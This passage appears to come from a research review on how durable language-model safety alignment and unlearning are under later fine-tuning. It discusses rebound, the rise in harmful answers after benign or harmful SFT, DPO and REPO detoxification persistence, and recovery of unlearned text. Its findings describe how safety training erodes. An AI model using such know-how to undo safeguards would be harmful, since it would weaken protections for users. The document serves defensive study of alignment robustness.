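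In the other test, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers or favourable film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started out better but got worse faster, and the decline later slowed. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. They call this "rebound". However, the drop could come from learning the negative examples, without any pull towards pretraining.

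Rebound implies that a deeper change reverts faster, which is hard to reconcile with the view that alignment is fragile because the weights moved too little. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which uses the elasticity account, explicitly describes deeper alignment as a larger departure that creates a stronger restoring force. All these experiments trained on examples, not preference pairs, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that cost kept them from checking elasticity across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

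### What later fine-tuning does to safety

Later training can weaken safety even when the data are harmless. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models on ordinary tasks and measured how often each then gave harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 1.5% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 1.8% for Gemma 1.1 7B Instruct. "Constrained" refers to a protective version of SFT that they designed.

| Later training task | Llama 2, ordinary SFT | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary SFT | Gemma, constrained |
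|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising chats | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Ordinary SFT seriously weakened Llama's safety in two of the three tasks but hardly affected Gemma's. Deliberately harmful training data did much more damage to both models. A small weight change is unlikely to explain what protected Gemma, because at the common SFT learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, six steps can move a weight as far as the whole UltraFeedback epoch could at the common DPO rate.

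The constrained version reduces the gradient for a token as its probability rises above the aligned model's. If training has raised a token's log-probability by d, the constrained version multiplies its gradient by 2σ(−βₜd), where σ is the sigmoid. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. A rise of 1 nat therefore reduces this factor to 0.24 at the second token but only to 0.95 at the tenth.

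Constraining the outputs at the first few token positions during fine-tuning protected most of Llama's safety. The model still learned the new tasks nearly as well, except in mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of the 41.7% reached without the constraint. The constraint doesn't limit how far the weights can move, and its success suggests that safety was lost mainly through changes to the opening tokens.

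Preference training can also survive some later training. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO and its own method, REPO, to make GPT-2 medium and Gemma 2B less toxic. REPO trains the model until a small classifier can't distinguish its activations on toxic text from those on harmless text. A KL term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to those of the original model.

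They then trained the models a little further, either on harmless text or on a few toxic examples. From their toxicity scores, we can work out how much of the original reduction remained:

| Model and test prompts | DPO, then harmless text | DPO, then toxic text | REPO, then harmless text | REPO, then toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, similar to training | 97% | 59% | 98% | 68% |
| GPT-2, other prompts | 96% | 54% | over 99% | 71% |
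| Gemma, similar to training | 63% | 63% | 95% | 80% |
| Gemma, other prompts | 75% | 75% | over 99% | 85% |

In GPT-2, almost all of DPO's effect remained after the harmless training, and more than half remained after training on the toxic examples, so the effect of a small update can last. The Gemma results for DPO are harder to trust because the scores after the two kinds of training are identical to three decimal places on both sets of prompts.

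REPO also changed the weights more than DPO did, and its effect lasted better. This is consistent with a larger weight change making the effect more durable, but REPO also had a different objective and acted more on the later layers, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

### Durability measured against weight distance

The most direct test comes from unlearning, where developers train a model to forget particular data. Siddiqui and colleagues had argued that moving the weights further from the original makes the removed knowledge harder to recover, according to *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026). Chen and colleagues tested this by further training 30 unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and measuring how much of the forgotten text returned.

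Weight distance only weakly predicted recovery. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a greater distance always went with less recovery. In the 3B models it was only −0.17. Some pairs of models had moved almost equally far but differed greatly in how much they recovered. For example, the unlearning methods NPO and RMU moved the 1B model by 0.75 and 0.77. After further training, the average recovery score rose by 0.12 with NPO and by 0.42 with RMU.

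Chen and colleagues found that it mattered more which weights had moved. For each weight W with input j, they calculated its importance for the text to be forgotten and for the text to be kept:

F = |W| × (input size on forgotten text) / (input size on kept text),

R = |W| × (input size on kept text) / (input size on forgotten text).

Their score is the cosine similarity between F and the squared weight changes, minus the cosine similarity between R and the same changes. It is high when the update falls mostly on weights that matter for the forgotten text. The score's correlation with recovery was −0.78. When they left out the models made by their own unlearning method, which follows the same principle, the correlation was still −0.74, while distance's correlation with recovery shrank to −0.10.

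This happens because a weight's gradient has its input as a factor, so later training can hardly move a weight whose input stays near zero on the new data. Even a small change stored in such weights can survive a lot of further training. The protection weakens if the new data include the forgotten material, because the inputs to those weights then become active again. The score still predicted recovery in that harder test, which produced the correlations above.

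*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) took unlearned models that quickly relearned what they had lost, and trained new models with random starting weights to imitate them. The new models behaved the same way but relearned much more slowly. Their weights were presumably far from the original ones, but they probably relearned more slowly because they had never been trained on the forgotten material.

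Moving a model's weights a long way can't by itself make a change durable. The cancelling rotations described earlier move the weights far, but they wouldn't protect the model's answers from later training with plain gradient descent. Similarly, in Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment, changes in outputs predicted forgetting much better than changes in weights did.

No one seems to have made a comparable measurement for preference alignment. One could start several DPO runs from the same SFT model, choose checkpoints that behave alike but differ in ‖Δθ‖, and give them all the same additional training. If the checkpoints with larger ‖Δθ‖ didn't keep their aligned behaviour longer, weight distance would be a poor guide to the durability of alignment too.
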